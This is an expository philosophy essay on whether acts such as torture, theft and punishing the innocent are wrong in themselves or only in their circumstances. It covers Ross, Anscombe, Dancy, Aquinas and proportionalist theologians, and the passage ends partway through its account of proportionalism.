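# Acts wrong in themselves and acts wrong only in their circumstances

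## Acts, circumstances and moral verdicts

Moral philosophers distinguish acts that are wrong because of their kind from acts that are wrong only because of the circumstances. Taking a neighbour's car is usually wrong, but not if the neighbour has agreed to lend it. Most people would also see nothing wrong in taking it without asking if a child was bleeding badly and no ambulance could come in time. Knowing only that a man drove off in another man's car is therefore not enough to judge whether he acted wrongly.

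Many people hold that torturing a prisoner, by contrast, is wrong whoever the prisoner is, whatever he has done and whatever the torturer hopes to gain. They need to know only that an act is torture to judge it wrong. Some people who disagree still accept that torture is wrong in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, an act can be inherently wrong and still be justified in an extreme emergency, if refraining from it would be a much greater evil. "Wrong in itself" evidently has more than one sense, and telling the senses apart requires a few simpler concepts.

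### Act types, act tokens and circumstances

Three Honda Civics in a car park are three cars of one kind, or three tokens of one type in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*. The same distinction applies to acts. An act type is a kind of act that many people can perform on many occasions, and an act token is one particular performance. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, gives telling a lie as an example of a type, and the lie someone told his grandmother last Christmas about whether he liked the sweater she had bought him as an example of a token.

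Philosophers disagree about whether it is primarily types of act that are right or wrong, or tokens, the particular acts people perform. On one view, which Dunn attributes to John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, it is primarily types, and a token is wrong only because it belongs to a wrong type. On the rival view, which he attributes to Jonathan Dancy and Iris Murdoch, only tokens are right or wrong. A ban on torture is a claim about a type, but nobody can perform a type without performing a token of it, so the ban has force only if every token of torture is wrong.

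A circumstance is a fact about the case that is not part of the description under which someone judges the act. Whether the owner consented is a circumstance if the description is "taking a car", but "stealing a car" already includes the lack of consent.

An intention is what the agent sets out to achieve, either as an end or as a means to a further end. A consequence is what the act brings about, whether or not the agent meant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes intending a bad result from predicting it, risking it and causing it. The man who takes the car for the injured child may know that his neighbour will miss a train. He predicts and causes the missed train, but it is not part of his plan. A would-be killer whose shot misses intends a death but does not cause one.

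Some act types include an intention. Torture is one, so a person who accidentally burns someone with a hot iron has not tortured them. Other act types include a consequence, as killing includes a death. Whether an intention or a consequence counts as a circumstance therefore depends on the act type.

### Reasons and overall verdicts

An act can have something against it and still be the right thing to do. Ross (1930) gives the standard account of this in *The Right and the Good*. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way he finds that he could help the victims of a serious accident. He ought to help them and break the promise. Ross thought this was because the man has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and the second is more pressing in these circumstances. He preferred this explanation to the view that the man ought to help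 because helping produces more good.

Ross called each of these a "prima facie duty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this notion as the most innovative element of his theory. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. It would be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross's provisional list has duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. He thought the duty not to harm was stricter than the duty to help.

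Ross also apologised for the name "prima facie", which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the act. Philosophers now often use "pro tanto" instead. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. An outweighed reason does not disappear. Ross observed that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and ought to make it up to the other person. Similarly, the man who took the car owes his neighbour an explanation and should probably replace the petrol he used.

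Ross compared the overall verdict on an act to the movement of a body under several forces. Gravity pulls the body one way, but where it actually goes depends on all the forces together. Likewise, an act may tend to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tend to be right because it relieves distress, but whether it is actually right depends on its whole nature. Ross contrasted this with geometry, where any triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles. He held that no act is guaranteed to be right in that way merely because it fits some general description.

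If the same holds for wrongness, no act is wrong overall simply because of its type. Ross's argument does not quite establish this. He reasons that every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it, since almost any act that benefits one person harms someone else. A defender of an absolute ban can agree, and add that a few features are bad enough to make an act wrong no matter what counts in its favor. Ross's examples are broken promises and lies, which fit his view better than torture does.

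### Consequentialism, deontology and absolutism

Consequentialists judge a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure these by happiness or welfare, while others also consider such things as how fairly welfare is distributed. In principle, any kind of act can be right if its results are good enough. Critics often reply with the case of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If the choice has no other relevant effects, a simple consequentialism requires the killing.

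Deontologists judge choices at least partly by something other than their results, usually by whether they conform to a moral norm. Consequentialists can also count a killing as bad in its own right, so the two views don't differ simply in that one cares about acts and the other about what comes afterwards. They can disagree when one killing would prevent several. The consequentialist Rawling describes in *Deontology* wants as few killings as possible, and so may require a person to kill an innocent if that is the only way to stop other people from killing more. Many deontologists say that the person must not kill even then.

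Ross argued for the deontological side with an example. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and all other effects are equal. If only results matter, one should break the promise, but Ross thought that few people would accept this. A consequentialist can answer that other effects are never equal, because a broken promise damages the trust on which promising depends. Ross replied that we can always imagine a benefit just large enough to outweigh the lost trust, and the promise still seems binding. He added that if two men are dying alone together, a promise between them still counts for something, although breaking it could not affect anyone's confidence in promises. The argument rests on a shared intuition, as Ross admitted, and it shows at most that a promise has weight of its own. He accepted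 that a much larger difference in good could justify breaking one.

Moral absolutists hold that at least one type of act is prohibited in every situation, whatever the consequences. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally taught that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. On Ross's reading, Kant held that one may not break a promise or lie, even to relieve distress. Many deontologists are not absolutists. Threshold deontologists, for example, think that a prohibition gives way once the harm of obeying it passes some level. An absolutist also doesn't have to be strict about everything. Someone who thinks torture is wrong in every situation can think about borrowed cars as other people do.

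### Evaluation by situation

A situation-relative evaluation is a method that takes a situation and the options open in it and returns which of the options are permissible there. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What matters and how it matters*, use a device of this kind, which they call a rightness function. It assigns to each context the set of actions that are permissible in that context. The simplest notation has three parts:

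- s is a situation, including every fact about it that might matter morally;
- A(s) is the set of options open to the agent in s;
- P(s) is the set of permissible options in s, and every member of P(s) is also a member of A(s).

The options in A(s) are alternatives in the sense given by the *Glossary* to Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism*: they belong to one agent at one time, no two of them can be performed together, and together they cover everything the agent could do. An option is better understood as a candidate act, described closely enough for the agent to choose it. It is not yet an act token because, as Onora O'Neill, whose work Dunn discusses, points out, there is no particular act until somebody has done it.

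The car case needs only two options, "take" and "leave", so A(s) = {take, leave} throughout.

| Situation | Facts | P(s) | Status of taking the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | The owner has not agreed. The man wants to save himself a walk to the shops. | {leave} | impermissible |
| s₂ | The owner has agreed. The errand is the same. | {take, leave} | optional |
| s₃ | The owner has not agreed and nobody can reach him. A child is bleeding badly and there is no other way to get her to hospital in time. | {take} | obligatory |

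Someone who thinks the rescue in s₃ is admirable but not required will put both options in P(s₃). Either way, the verdict on taking the car changes with the facts, although the act type is the same in every row.

Pro tanto reasons explain the changes. In s₁ the owner's claim to his car counts against taking it, and saving a short walk is far too little to outweigh that claim. In s₂ the owner has waived the claim. In s₃ he has not waived it, but the child's need outweighs it. P(s) contains none of this explanation. "Take" is in both P(s₂) and P(s₃), but the man owes the owner something only in s₃, where he took the car without permission. A consequentialist and a follower of Ross could also agree on every row of the table and disagree about why each row is correct. Dietrich and List use the phrase "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content" for the general fact that verdicts alone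 do not determine the theory behind them.

### Why this is not moral relativism

The claim that moral verdicts depend on the situation is different from moral relativism, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the main form of relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people. On this view, "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another.

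The philosopher Joseph G. Moore (2006) used an example from sport to distinguish relativity to circumstances from relativity to opinion. Knocking an opponent over may be fine on a football field and wrong in a presidential debate. Whether this type of act is wrong therefore depends on the circumstances, but it does not follow that the wrongness of a particular shove in a particular debate depends on the opinions of whoever is judging it. Thomas Pogge (2011) endorsed the same contrast, which a teacher had put to him. A single standard can make different acts right in different circumstances, whereas relativism allows different acts to be right in the same circumstances.

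A universalist has one function P for everybody, but a relativist needs a function P_g for each group g, and these functions can return different permissible sets for the same s. Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that the relativist allows the basic moral principles themselves to vary, at least to some extent, from society to society. A universalist keeps the principles fixed and lets the facts vary, including facts about customs. In a village where neighbours leave their keys out for anyone to use, the custom is evidence that the owner consents, and it belongs in the description of s like any other fact.

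The word "absolute" adds to the confusion, because it can mean "not relative to a culture" as well as "without exceptions". Moore uses it in the first sense when he says that a shove in the debate would have been absolutely wrong. In "absolute prohibition", it has the second sense. The two properties are independent. A universalist may think that no act type is wrong in every situation, and a relativist may belong to a society whose code bans torture without exception.

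### Act types with a constant verdict

An act type T is absolutely prohibited if, in every situation s, no option of type T is in P(s). Taking a car is not absolutely prohibited, since s₂ and s₃ are counterexamples. The absolutist about torture claims that torture has no such counterexamples, whatever the other details of s.

The claim would be trivial if T could include any amount of detail. A type such as "taking a car without consent, to save a short walk, when nobody is in need" gets the same verdict in every situation because the description already contains the circumstances that matter. Absolutists make a stronger claim about short descriptions such as "torture". That description omits how many lives are at stake and what the prisoner has done, and absolutists hold that adding those facts never changes the verdict. They can still accept that the verdict on other acts, such as taking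 a car without consent, depends on the situation.

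## Three meanings of "wrong in itself"

Someone who calls torture wrong in itself may mean that it is absolutely prohibited. They may also mean only that there is always a moral reason against it, or that its wrongness lies in the act and not in its effects. These claims are easy to confuse, so it helps to state them separately.

Let T be an act type such as torture, s any situation, and a any option of type T that is available in s.

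- Ground claim: if a's being of type T counts against a in s, it does so in its own right, and not because of some circumstance or effect outside the description of T. There is at least one situation where it does count against a.
- Constant-reason claim: for every s and every a, a's being of type T counts against a, although other reasons may outweigh it.
- Absolute prohibition: for every s and every a, a is not in P(s).

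The ground claim is about what makes torture wrong when it is wrong, not how often it is wrong. The constant-reason claim covers every situation, but the reason may come from something that always accompanies the act, such as a risk, rather than from the act itself. Only the absolute prohibition determines which options are permissible.

### Which claims entail which

Each row of the table gives an example where one claim holds and another fails.

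| Claim that holds | Claim that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground claim | Absolute prohibition | Breaking a promise has something against it in its own right, but is permissible when accident victims need help. |
| Constant-reason claim | Absolute prohibition | Breaking a promise always has something against it, but is permissible in the same case. |
| Ground claim | Constant-reason claim | Pain counts against an act in its own right, but not when Satan is pained by other people's good deeds. |
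| Constant-reason claim | Ground claim | Every lie has something against it, but only because every lie risks a loss of trust. |
| Absolute prohibition | Ground claim | Torture is never permissible, but only because any exception would spread. |
| Absolute prohibition | Constant-reason claim | By coincidence, whenever anyone could ring a certain bell, somebody urgently needs their help elsewhere. |

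The promise examples are Ross's. Some people similarly think torture is inherently wrong but justifiable in an extreme emergency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture, some theorists who reject an absolute moral prohibition because they think such an emergency can justify torture, including Tibor Machan, Seumas Miller and Jeff McMahan, still hold that no state should ever legalise it.

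Giving a constant reason great weight does not turn it into an absolute prohibition, because someone can always imagine a benefit large enough to outweigh a finite reason. Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, defends an absolute ban on torture but rejects explaining it by weight. If weight were the issue, he argues, a road system serving millions of people for decades might outweigh the mild and temporary enslavement of a small number. An absolutist of his kind has to say that benefits cannot be weighed against the ban at all.

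The difference between an absolute prohibition and the ground claim matters in practice because much of the case against torture concerns its effects. Fried discusses several writers who argue from those effects. Henry Shue accepted that torture to obtain information might be justified in theory, but thought that interrogators almost never have the certainty they would need and that no institution could confine the practice to rare cases. Jeremy Waldron argues that law which allows torture becomes corrupt. Richard Posner would ban torture outright and make unacknowledged exceptions, since he expects any regular procedure to lead to overuse. Fried's own objection does not depend on torture's effects. He writes that torture would be wrong "Even if it led to nothing other than itself."

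On Fried's reading, Shue, Waldron and Posner all leave some room for exceptions. A rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, could reject all exceptions on similar grounds. If people would abuse any exception to a rule against torture, the best rule may have none. Every act of torture would then be impermissible because people would abuse exceptions, not because of what torture is.

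This only works if "every situation" means every situation people could face in a world like ours. In an imaginary world where exceptions never spread, the rule-consequentialist would have to allow some, but Fried would not. A fairly good test of whether someone accepts the ground claim is therefore to ask what they would think of the act if it had none of its usual bad effects. The lying example has the same limit, since a lie between Ross's two dying men would not damage anyone's trust. The bell example is weaker still. People who believe in absolute prohibitions don't mean that an act just happens to be wrong every time, and it is easy to imagine somebody ringing the bell when nobody needs help.

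### Malum in se and malum prohibitum

Lawyers use two Latin terms for what sounds like the same distinction. *Explaining the Principle of Mala in Se* (Dige, 2012) says that criminal law uses *malum in se* for crimes that are "inherently nefarious" and *malum prohibitum* for acts that are wrong merely because they are against the law. For example, driving on the left in France is wrong because French law requires drivers to keep right, while assault would be wrong even if no statute prohibited it.

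The legal pair is closest to the ground claim, but it contrasts the nature of an act with a rule, not with the circumstances. It also doesn't determine whether exceptions are allowed. Taking people's property without their consent would be wrong even if no law forbade theft, yet a man may take his neighbour's car to get a bleeding child to hospital. Conversely, a legislature could pass a parking rule with no exceptions, even for ambulances, and breaking it would still be only *malum prohibitum*.

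Writers on the ethics of war use *malum in se* for weapons and methods that soldiers should never use. Dige quotes a list by Brian Orend that includes mass rape, genocide, poison, disguising soldiers as Red Cross workers, and forcing captured soldiers to fight against their own side. He then asks whether "evil in itself" is just shorthand for other faults. It may be in the case of land mines. Most of their victims are civilians, but an army could arguably avoid this by laying them only in clearly marked areas, like the minefield between North and South Korea. The wrong would then lie in how armies use land mines.

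Dige thinks no such explanation works for rape. It would still be wrong if soldiers raped only enemy combatants, and he is inclined to think it would be just as bad. The fact that rape is hardly ever militarily necessary doesn't explain why it is wrong either. His explanation is that there are ways of suffering that nobody should have to endure, whatever they have done. He treats whether this leads to an absolute prohibition as a further question. It might not, since someone could agree with him about rape and torture and still think some catastrophe would be worse.

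### Anscombe on what is unjust in itself

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) distinguished what is intrinsically unjust from what is unjust given the circumstances. She preferred "unjust" to "morally wrong" because she thought the special moral sense of "wrong" came from belief in divine law and made little sense without it.

Anscombe's example of an intrinsically unjust act is getting a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do. People can do this by bribing witnesses, by making a rule under which he counts as having done it, or by openly not caring whether he did. Her examples of acts that are unjust only in normal circumstances include failing to pay debts, breaking contracts, and taking people's property without legal procedure. Suppose the only way to divert a flood is to use a man's machine to set off an explosion that will destroy the machine. Anscombe thought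 his claim to the machine could then become "a nullity", so using it would not be unjust.

A follower of Ross would say instead that the owner still has a claim during the flood, but that other reasons outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Ross's theory with a similar example, in which morality requires an unjust action because it can save Holland from flooding. Both accounts allow the same act, but it is unjust only on the Rossian account. Anscombe treated "unjust" as something like an overall verdict on the act, which depends partly on the circumstances.

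She did not think that better consequences always make an unjust act just. Whether they do depends largely on what is reasonable, and she held that people can give examples of this but cannot lay down a rule for it. Whether a debtor may pay late depends on the debt, the delay and the people involved.

Anscombe held that no circumstance or expected consequence can make it just for a court to punish an innocent man, unless it changes the description of what the court is doing. Evidence that he committed the crime after all would change that description, but the prospect of preventing a riot would not. She thought that anyone who disputed this was only pretending not to know what "unjust" means, because the case is a paradigm of injustice.

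If she is right, then any option of this type is unjust in every situation s. An absolute prohibition needs the further premise that an unjust option is never permissible. Anscombe granted that, in the ordinary sense of "ought", a person can reasonably ask whether he ought to commit an injustice. Believers in divine law answer that God forbids it. Plato and Aristotle answered, roughly, that injustice spoils a person's life in essentials, even if he gains by it in other ways. Anscombe thought this second answer had a huge gap in it, because philosophers had no adequate account of human action, of virtue or, above all, of human flourishing.

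Anscombe gave no argument to those who remained unconvinced. If someone thinks in advance that procuring the execution of an innocent man might be open to consideration, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." When she first read the paper, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answered that giving in to people who made such a demand offered little hope of peace. She added that nobody can know in advance that there are only two options, since the government might pretend to comply while arranging the man's escape. Both replies are sensible, but neither helps if the man cannot escape and the threat is sincere. Anscombe did establish that people who would execute him cannot defend the act as just and must instead defend it as an injustice worth committing.

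For Anscombe, the difference between a constant reason and an absolute prohibition mattered more than how Ross differed from the consequentialists. Ross gave certain kinds of act a moral weight of their own, but he thought the national interest could outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent man. She therefore grouped him with the consequentialists and contrasted them all with what she called the Hebrew-Christian ethic. That ethic forbids certain acts because of their kind, whatever the consequences, and so combines the ground claim with an absolute prohibition. Her examples are killing the innocent, punishing one person for what another did, treachery, idolatry, sodomy, adultery and falsely professing a faith. They don't include torture, and they do include some acts that many people today see nothing wrong with. Someone can agree with Anscombe that absolute prohibitions are possible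 but disagree with her about which acts they cover.

### Dancy on reasons that change direction

Ross thought that certain features, such as breaking a promise, always count against an act. Dancy, a moral particularist, disagrees. He thinks that circumstances can outweigh an objection, remove it, or turn it into a point in favour. His view goes beyond the observation that circumstances alter cases, which Chappell (2005) treats as a platitude in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of the same name.

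In his encyclopedia entry, he divides moral principles into absolute ones, which settle whether an act is right or wrong overall, and contributory ones, which give only one consideration for or against it. He argues against both. Two absolute principles cannot conflict and both be true. If one makes every act of some kind wrong, and another makes every act of some other kind right, then a single act of both kinds shows that one of the principles is false. A morality made up entirely of absolute principles therefore cannot include real conflict between reasons. This is a good objection to such a morality, but somebody can accept one or two absolute prohibitions and leave the rest of morality to reasons that Ross would recognise, which can conflict.

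Dancy argues against contributory principles by appealing to holism about reasons. Harvard University's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) states holism as a claim about properties describable without moral terms. If such a property gives a reason for or against an action in some circumstance, then in some other possible circumstance it gives the opposite reason, or no reason at all. If holism is true, the constant-reason claim is false of every act type describable without moral terms.

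The first example comes from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if a woman knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that something looks red to her is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is no longer even a weak reason, outweighed by other evidence, to believe that the thing is red. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but Dancy thinks that it is no reason at all if he stole the book from a library. Causing pain is usually a reason against an action, but Dancy thinks that the pain every right action causes Satan is no reason to avoid doing right.

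The Harvard handout gives several ways to resist such examples. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain can insist that Satan's pain counts a little, and that people overlook it because they are judging Satan and not the action. For the stolen book, a critic can say that Dancy has stated only part of the reason to return a book. The full reason is that one borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that reason may never change. Dancy replies that this confuses a reason with an enabler, a condition that allows something else to be a reason. For example, a man should do something because he promised to do it. The promise binds him only if nobody forced it out of him, but the absence of force is not a further reason to do what he promised.

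This dispute determines whether the ground claim entails the constant-reason claim. Many philosophers assume that a full explanation guarantees what it explains. On that assumption, if being torture fully explains why there is a reason against one act, then there is the same reason against every other act of torture. Dancy rejects the assumption because an enabler that was present in one case may be missing in another. His critics can keep the assumption by counting the enablers as part of the explanation. But if the enablers include facts about the situation, the wrongness no longer comes from the kind of act alone.

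A defender of the constant-reason claim about torture does not have to settle this. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) distinguishes strong holism, which excludes reasons that never change direction, from weak holism, which allows some. Dancy accepts that there might be a few such reasons and denies only that morality depends on having a supply of them. The defender would therefore only need to show that torture is one of these few.

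Holism by itself does not refute absolute prohibitions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Dancy's opponents as replying that reasons may change direction according to rules. Kant, for example, arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. The value of happiness then varies with the case, but the moral law has no exceptions. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents", rather like the rule about the bell. His opponents say this depends on what moral properties are, not on holism.

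Cruelty is a natural test case. Dancy observes that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow as he works may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. He adds that a cruel response may be exactly what a situation calls for. He gives no example in the entry, and he needs one where the cruelty of an act is no objection to it at all. If the situation calls for cruelty because the alternative is worse, the cruelty still counts against the act but is outweighed, as Ross would say.

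According to another review of *Ethics Without Principles*, Crisp defends constant reasons by arguing that the virtues form a unity. On this view, mercy cannot make an act wrong, because a wrong act would not be properly merciful. One could similarly argue that a harsh answer is not really cruel if the person fully deserves it. Dancy rejects the unity of the virtues. Even if Crisp is right, the defence has the drawback of building part of the moral verdict into the word "cruel", so it is no surprise that cruelty always counts against an act.

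Pain is a better test, since people can recognise it without making a moral judgement. In his later paper, Crisp argues that it is hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. The restriction to non-rational beings excludes Satan, and also criminals, who some people think deserve to suffer. A dog has no bad motives or guilt that might cancel the objection to hurting it.

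McKeever and Ridge's *Turning on Default Reasons* describes a problem for particularists. If any feature can be a reason in the right context, then pain seems to have the same moral status as the colour of someone's shoelaces. Dancy's compromise is that pain is bad by default. As the entry on particularism and generalism explains, this means that if a pain is not bad, something must explain why, but nothing more is needed to make it bad. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold a related view, that "pain is bad" is true in normal or privileged conditions but has exceptions.

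A default reason is weaker than a constant one, because it allows that in some situation nothing might count against torture. Such a situation is hard to describe. Consent often removes the objection to causing pain, as when someone asks for a tattoo, but a person who consents is not being tortured. The prisoner's guilt is a more plausible candidate, but people who would torture a guilty man as the lesser evil admit that it is an evil, so they accept that something still counts against it. To reject the constant-reason claim, they would have to say that his guilt removes every objection to torturing him.

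## How the description of an act decides what counts as a circumstance

The three claims about torture are all about a type of act, and every act belongs to many types at once. A man who drives off in his neighbour's car is turning a key, burning petrol, taking a car without permission and perhaps saving a child's life. The lack of permission is a circumstance under some of these descriptions and part of the act under others. If people can choose any description, they can apparently turn any circumstance into part of the act, or the other way round. The distinction between acts wrong in themselves and acts wrong only in their circumstances could then be merely a difference in wording.

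### Aristotle on names that imply badness

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats virtue as a mean between vices of excess and deficiency. A good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, at the right time and to the right extent, so whether anger is appropriate depends on the circumstances. But Aristotle adds that some feelings and actions have no mean, because their names "already imply badness". His examples are spite, shamelessness and envy among feelings, and adultery, theft and murder among actions. On his view, adultery is wrong regardless of the woman, the time or the manner.

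He could mean that these acts are always bad and that their names reflect this, or that people only use the names for acts they have already judged to be bad. His argument fits the second reading rather well, since he compares looking for the right amount of injustice to looking for the right amount of excess.

Adultery, murder and theft differ in whether wrongness is part of their definition. A person can recognise adultery, meaning sex between a married person and someone other than their spouse, without having any opinion about whether it is wrong. The claim that adultery is always wrong is therefore not true by definition, and might be false. "Murder" often just means wrongful killing, and in that sense murder is wrong by definition. It is harder to say whether wrongness is part of the definition of theft.

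### Aquinas on object, end and circumstances

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas uses theft as an example throughout his account of how acts get their moral character. In *The Circumstances of Human Acts*, he defines a circumstance as a condition that is outside the substance of an act but touches it in some way. He takes a list of seven from Cicero: who, what, where, by what means, why, how and when. Aristotle also lists what the act was done to, which Cicero included under "what".

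The same kind of fact can be a circumstance of one act and part of the substance of another. Aquinas says the fact that an object belongs to someone else is not a circumstance of stealing it, because without that fact there would be no theft, but the fact that the object is valuable is a circumstance. Similarly, if someone pours water over a man, the fact that the man gets wet is not a circumstance, but the fact that the water chills or heals him is.

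In *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, Aquinas says that an act can be good or bad because of its object, its circumstances or its end. The object is what the act deals with, as reason understands it, and it determines the act's species, or moral kind. Giving alms to a poor man is good in its species and stealing is bad, while picking up a leaf is neither. The end is what the agent is ultimately after. Suppose a man carries off a silver cup:

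| Fact | Place in Aquinas's scheme | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cup belongs to someone else. | Object | The act is theft. |
| The cup is very valuable. | Circumstance | The theft is worse. |
| He took it from a church. | A circumstance that becomes part of the object | The act is also sacrilege. |
| He wants to give the money to the poor. | End | The act is still wrong. |

The last row follows from the principle, which Aquinas took from Dionysius, that an act is good only if it is good in every respect. A single defect makes it bad, so a good end cannot make up for a bad object. If theft is bad because of its object, no situation can make it permissible, and the prohibition on it is absolute.

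The place where an act happens is normally a circumstance. But harming a sacred place is specifically contrary to reason, so Aquinas thought that when a cup is stolen from a church, the place becomes one of the main features of the object and gives the act a new species. The cup's value does not change the species, because it matters only if the cup belongs to someone else.

Aquinas also says that whenever a circumstance changes an act from good to bad, it must give the act a new species. Diem, in *Prima Secundae, Q. 18 and De Malo, Q. 2*, argues that this contradicts another part of the same text, where Aquinas allows something to make a good act bad while remaining a true circumstance. He finds a different account in Aquinas's *De Malo*. Whichever account is better, one can't use the scheme to work out what is wrong from a neutral description of the facts. To know whether the church is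 part of the act's object, one must already know that reason forbids taking things from churches.

Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas holds that someone in urgent and obvious need may take another person's property, openly or secretly, and may also do so to help a neighbour in such need. He thinks this is not properly theft, rather than a justified theft, because material things exist to meet human needs and the human division of property cannot override that purpose. On this view, the man who takes a car to get a bleeding child to hospital is not stealing it.

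This lets Aquinas say that theft is always wrong and still give the sensible answer about the car. But a critic may suspect him of saving the rule by redefining theft whenever an exception comes up. He has a fair reply in this case only because his view of what property is for gives him an independent reason to limit ownership.

### Prohibitions that are true by definition

If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" means only that wrongful killing is wrong. Any kind of act, even whistling, is always wrong if we count only the wrongful cases. A consequentialist who would kill one innocent person to save five can accept the rule and deny that this killing is murder, so the rule doesn't help anyone work out which killings are wrong.

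Broad (1914) noticed a related problem with the maxim that one must never do evil that good may come. It seems to imply that some acts are wrong however good their consequences, but people who quote it and also believe that pain is an evil do not treat their dentists as "moral lepers". They would obviously reply that the maxim is about moral evil, not pain. But if "evil" means "wrong", the maxim only forbids acts that are already wrong, and we need a different principle to determine which acts those are.

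The natural test is to describe the act without moral words and ask whether it is still wrong in every situation. Anscombe's example of getting a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do passes this test easily. One can tell that a court is doing this without first deciding whether it should. Lying passes if it means saying what one believes to be false in order to deceive. Theft can be described without moral words as taking what legally belongs to someone else, but then the man with the injured child is a thief, and few people would say that he acted wrongly.

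The test is probably too strict. The claim that it is always wrong to violate a person's rights uses a moral word, but it is not empty. A follower of Ross would reject it, because he thinks other reasons can outweigh a right. A prohibition is empty when its description of the act already contains the overall verdict. Whether torture can be described without a moral word depends on how one defines it.

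### Turning a verdict into an exceptionless rule

The opposite problem arises when the description contains no moral words but a great deal of detail. The verdicts on taking the car depended on whether the owner agreed and whether a child's life was at stake, so they seem to show that the wrongness of taking a car depends on the circumstances. But one rule forbids taking the car in just the case where those verdicts forbid it:

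*Never take a car without the owner's consent, unless someone's life depends on it and there is no other way to save them.*

This rule has no exceptions because they are already written into it. We can construct such a rule from any situation-relative evaluation. Let a be an option that is not in P(s), and define a narrower type, T*, as doing a in a situation exactly like s. Every act of type T* is impermissible, since P is the same for identical situations. T* therefore meets the formal definition of an absolutely prohibited type. There is one such type for every impermissible option in every situation, although most would take a very long time to describe. Dancy would doubt that anybody could replace them all with a manageable set of rules, but the argument doesn't depend on having one.

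Even a utilitarian accepts an exceptionless prohibition of this kind, since he thinks it is always wrong to produce less happiness than one could have. That description has no moral words in it, so it passes the test that "murder" failed, but accepting the prohibition does not make him an absolutist about killing or torture.

The rewriting works in the other direction too. Torture is one way of causing pain, and so is setting a broken leg. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong must therefore say that whether causing pain is wrong depends on the facts. If an act of torture is described as causing pain, it is wrong only because of its circumstances.

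The distinction survives if people first say which facts are supposed to make no difference. Let F be a list of such facts. An absolutist about torture might include how many lives the torture would save, what the prisoner has done and what the torturer hopes to achieve with the information. The absolutist then makes a claim in two parts:

- Nobody needs to know the facts in F to tell whether an option is of type T.
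- No option of type T is permissible, whatever the facts in F are.

The rule about cars fails the first part, because it mentions whether a life is at stake. The utilitarian's rule also fails, since one has to know an act's results to tell whether it produced less happiness than the alternatives. "Wrongful killing" fails as well if the number of lives saved can affect whether a killing is wrongful. Anscombe's example passes, because a court that knowingly punishes a man for something he did not do is doing so whether or not this prevents a riot. A consequentialist has to reject her claim about it, and cannot avoid this by redefining a word.

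This makes "wrong in itself" relative to a list of circumstances that make no difference to whether the act is wrong. Torture may be wrong regardless of how many lives are at stake, although whether an act is torture at all depends on consent. Similarly, the boiling point of water depends on altitude but not on the size of the pot. Absolutists therefore have to defend their choice of list, and cannot just appeal to the nature of the act.

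The rewriting argument is weaker against the ground claim, which is about why an act is wrong. The long rule about cars correctly identifies the cases in which taking one is wrong. But taking someone's car to go shopping is wrong because the car is his and he has not agreed, not because there is no dying child.

### The dispute among Catholic theologians

Catholic theologians argued about these questions for decades because their Church teaches that some acts are intrinsically evil. They even disagree about how old the idea is. According to *The Origin(s), Meaning, and Relevance*, a page from a University of Vienna project, John Dedek claimed in 1980 that it began with Durand of St. Pourçain in the fourteenth century. Dedek was referring to the idea of an act so deformed that no circumstances could make it good. Aquinas did not need that concept to reach much the same result, because he thought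 a bad object was enough to make an act bad.

The modern dispute began with Peter Knauer's 1965 article on the principle of double effect, which sometimes allows a person to cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend. Josef Fuchs, Bruno Schüller and Louis Janssens developed the view that became known as proportionalism, and Richard McCormick took up the debate in the United States. Knauer did not become a proportionalist. *Morality of Consequences* (1973), an article in *Theological Studies*, describes growing interest in the view that what one ought to do depends entirely on the consequences.

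Proportionalists distinguish moral evil from what they call pre-moral or ontic evil, such as pain, injury and death. A dentist who causes pain causes a pre-moral evil but does nothing wrong. Proportionalists hold that people should avoid causing such evils as far as they can, but may cause them for a proportionate reason. Whether an act is right therefore depends on all its good and bad effects in the situation. On this view "killing" describes a pre-moral evil, and one has to know more about the situation before judging the act.

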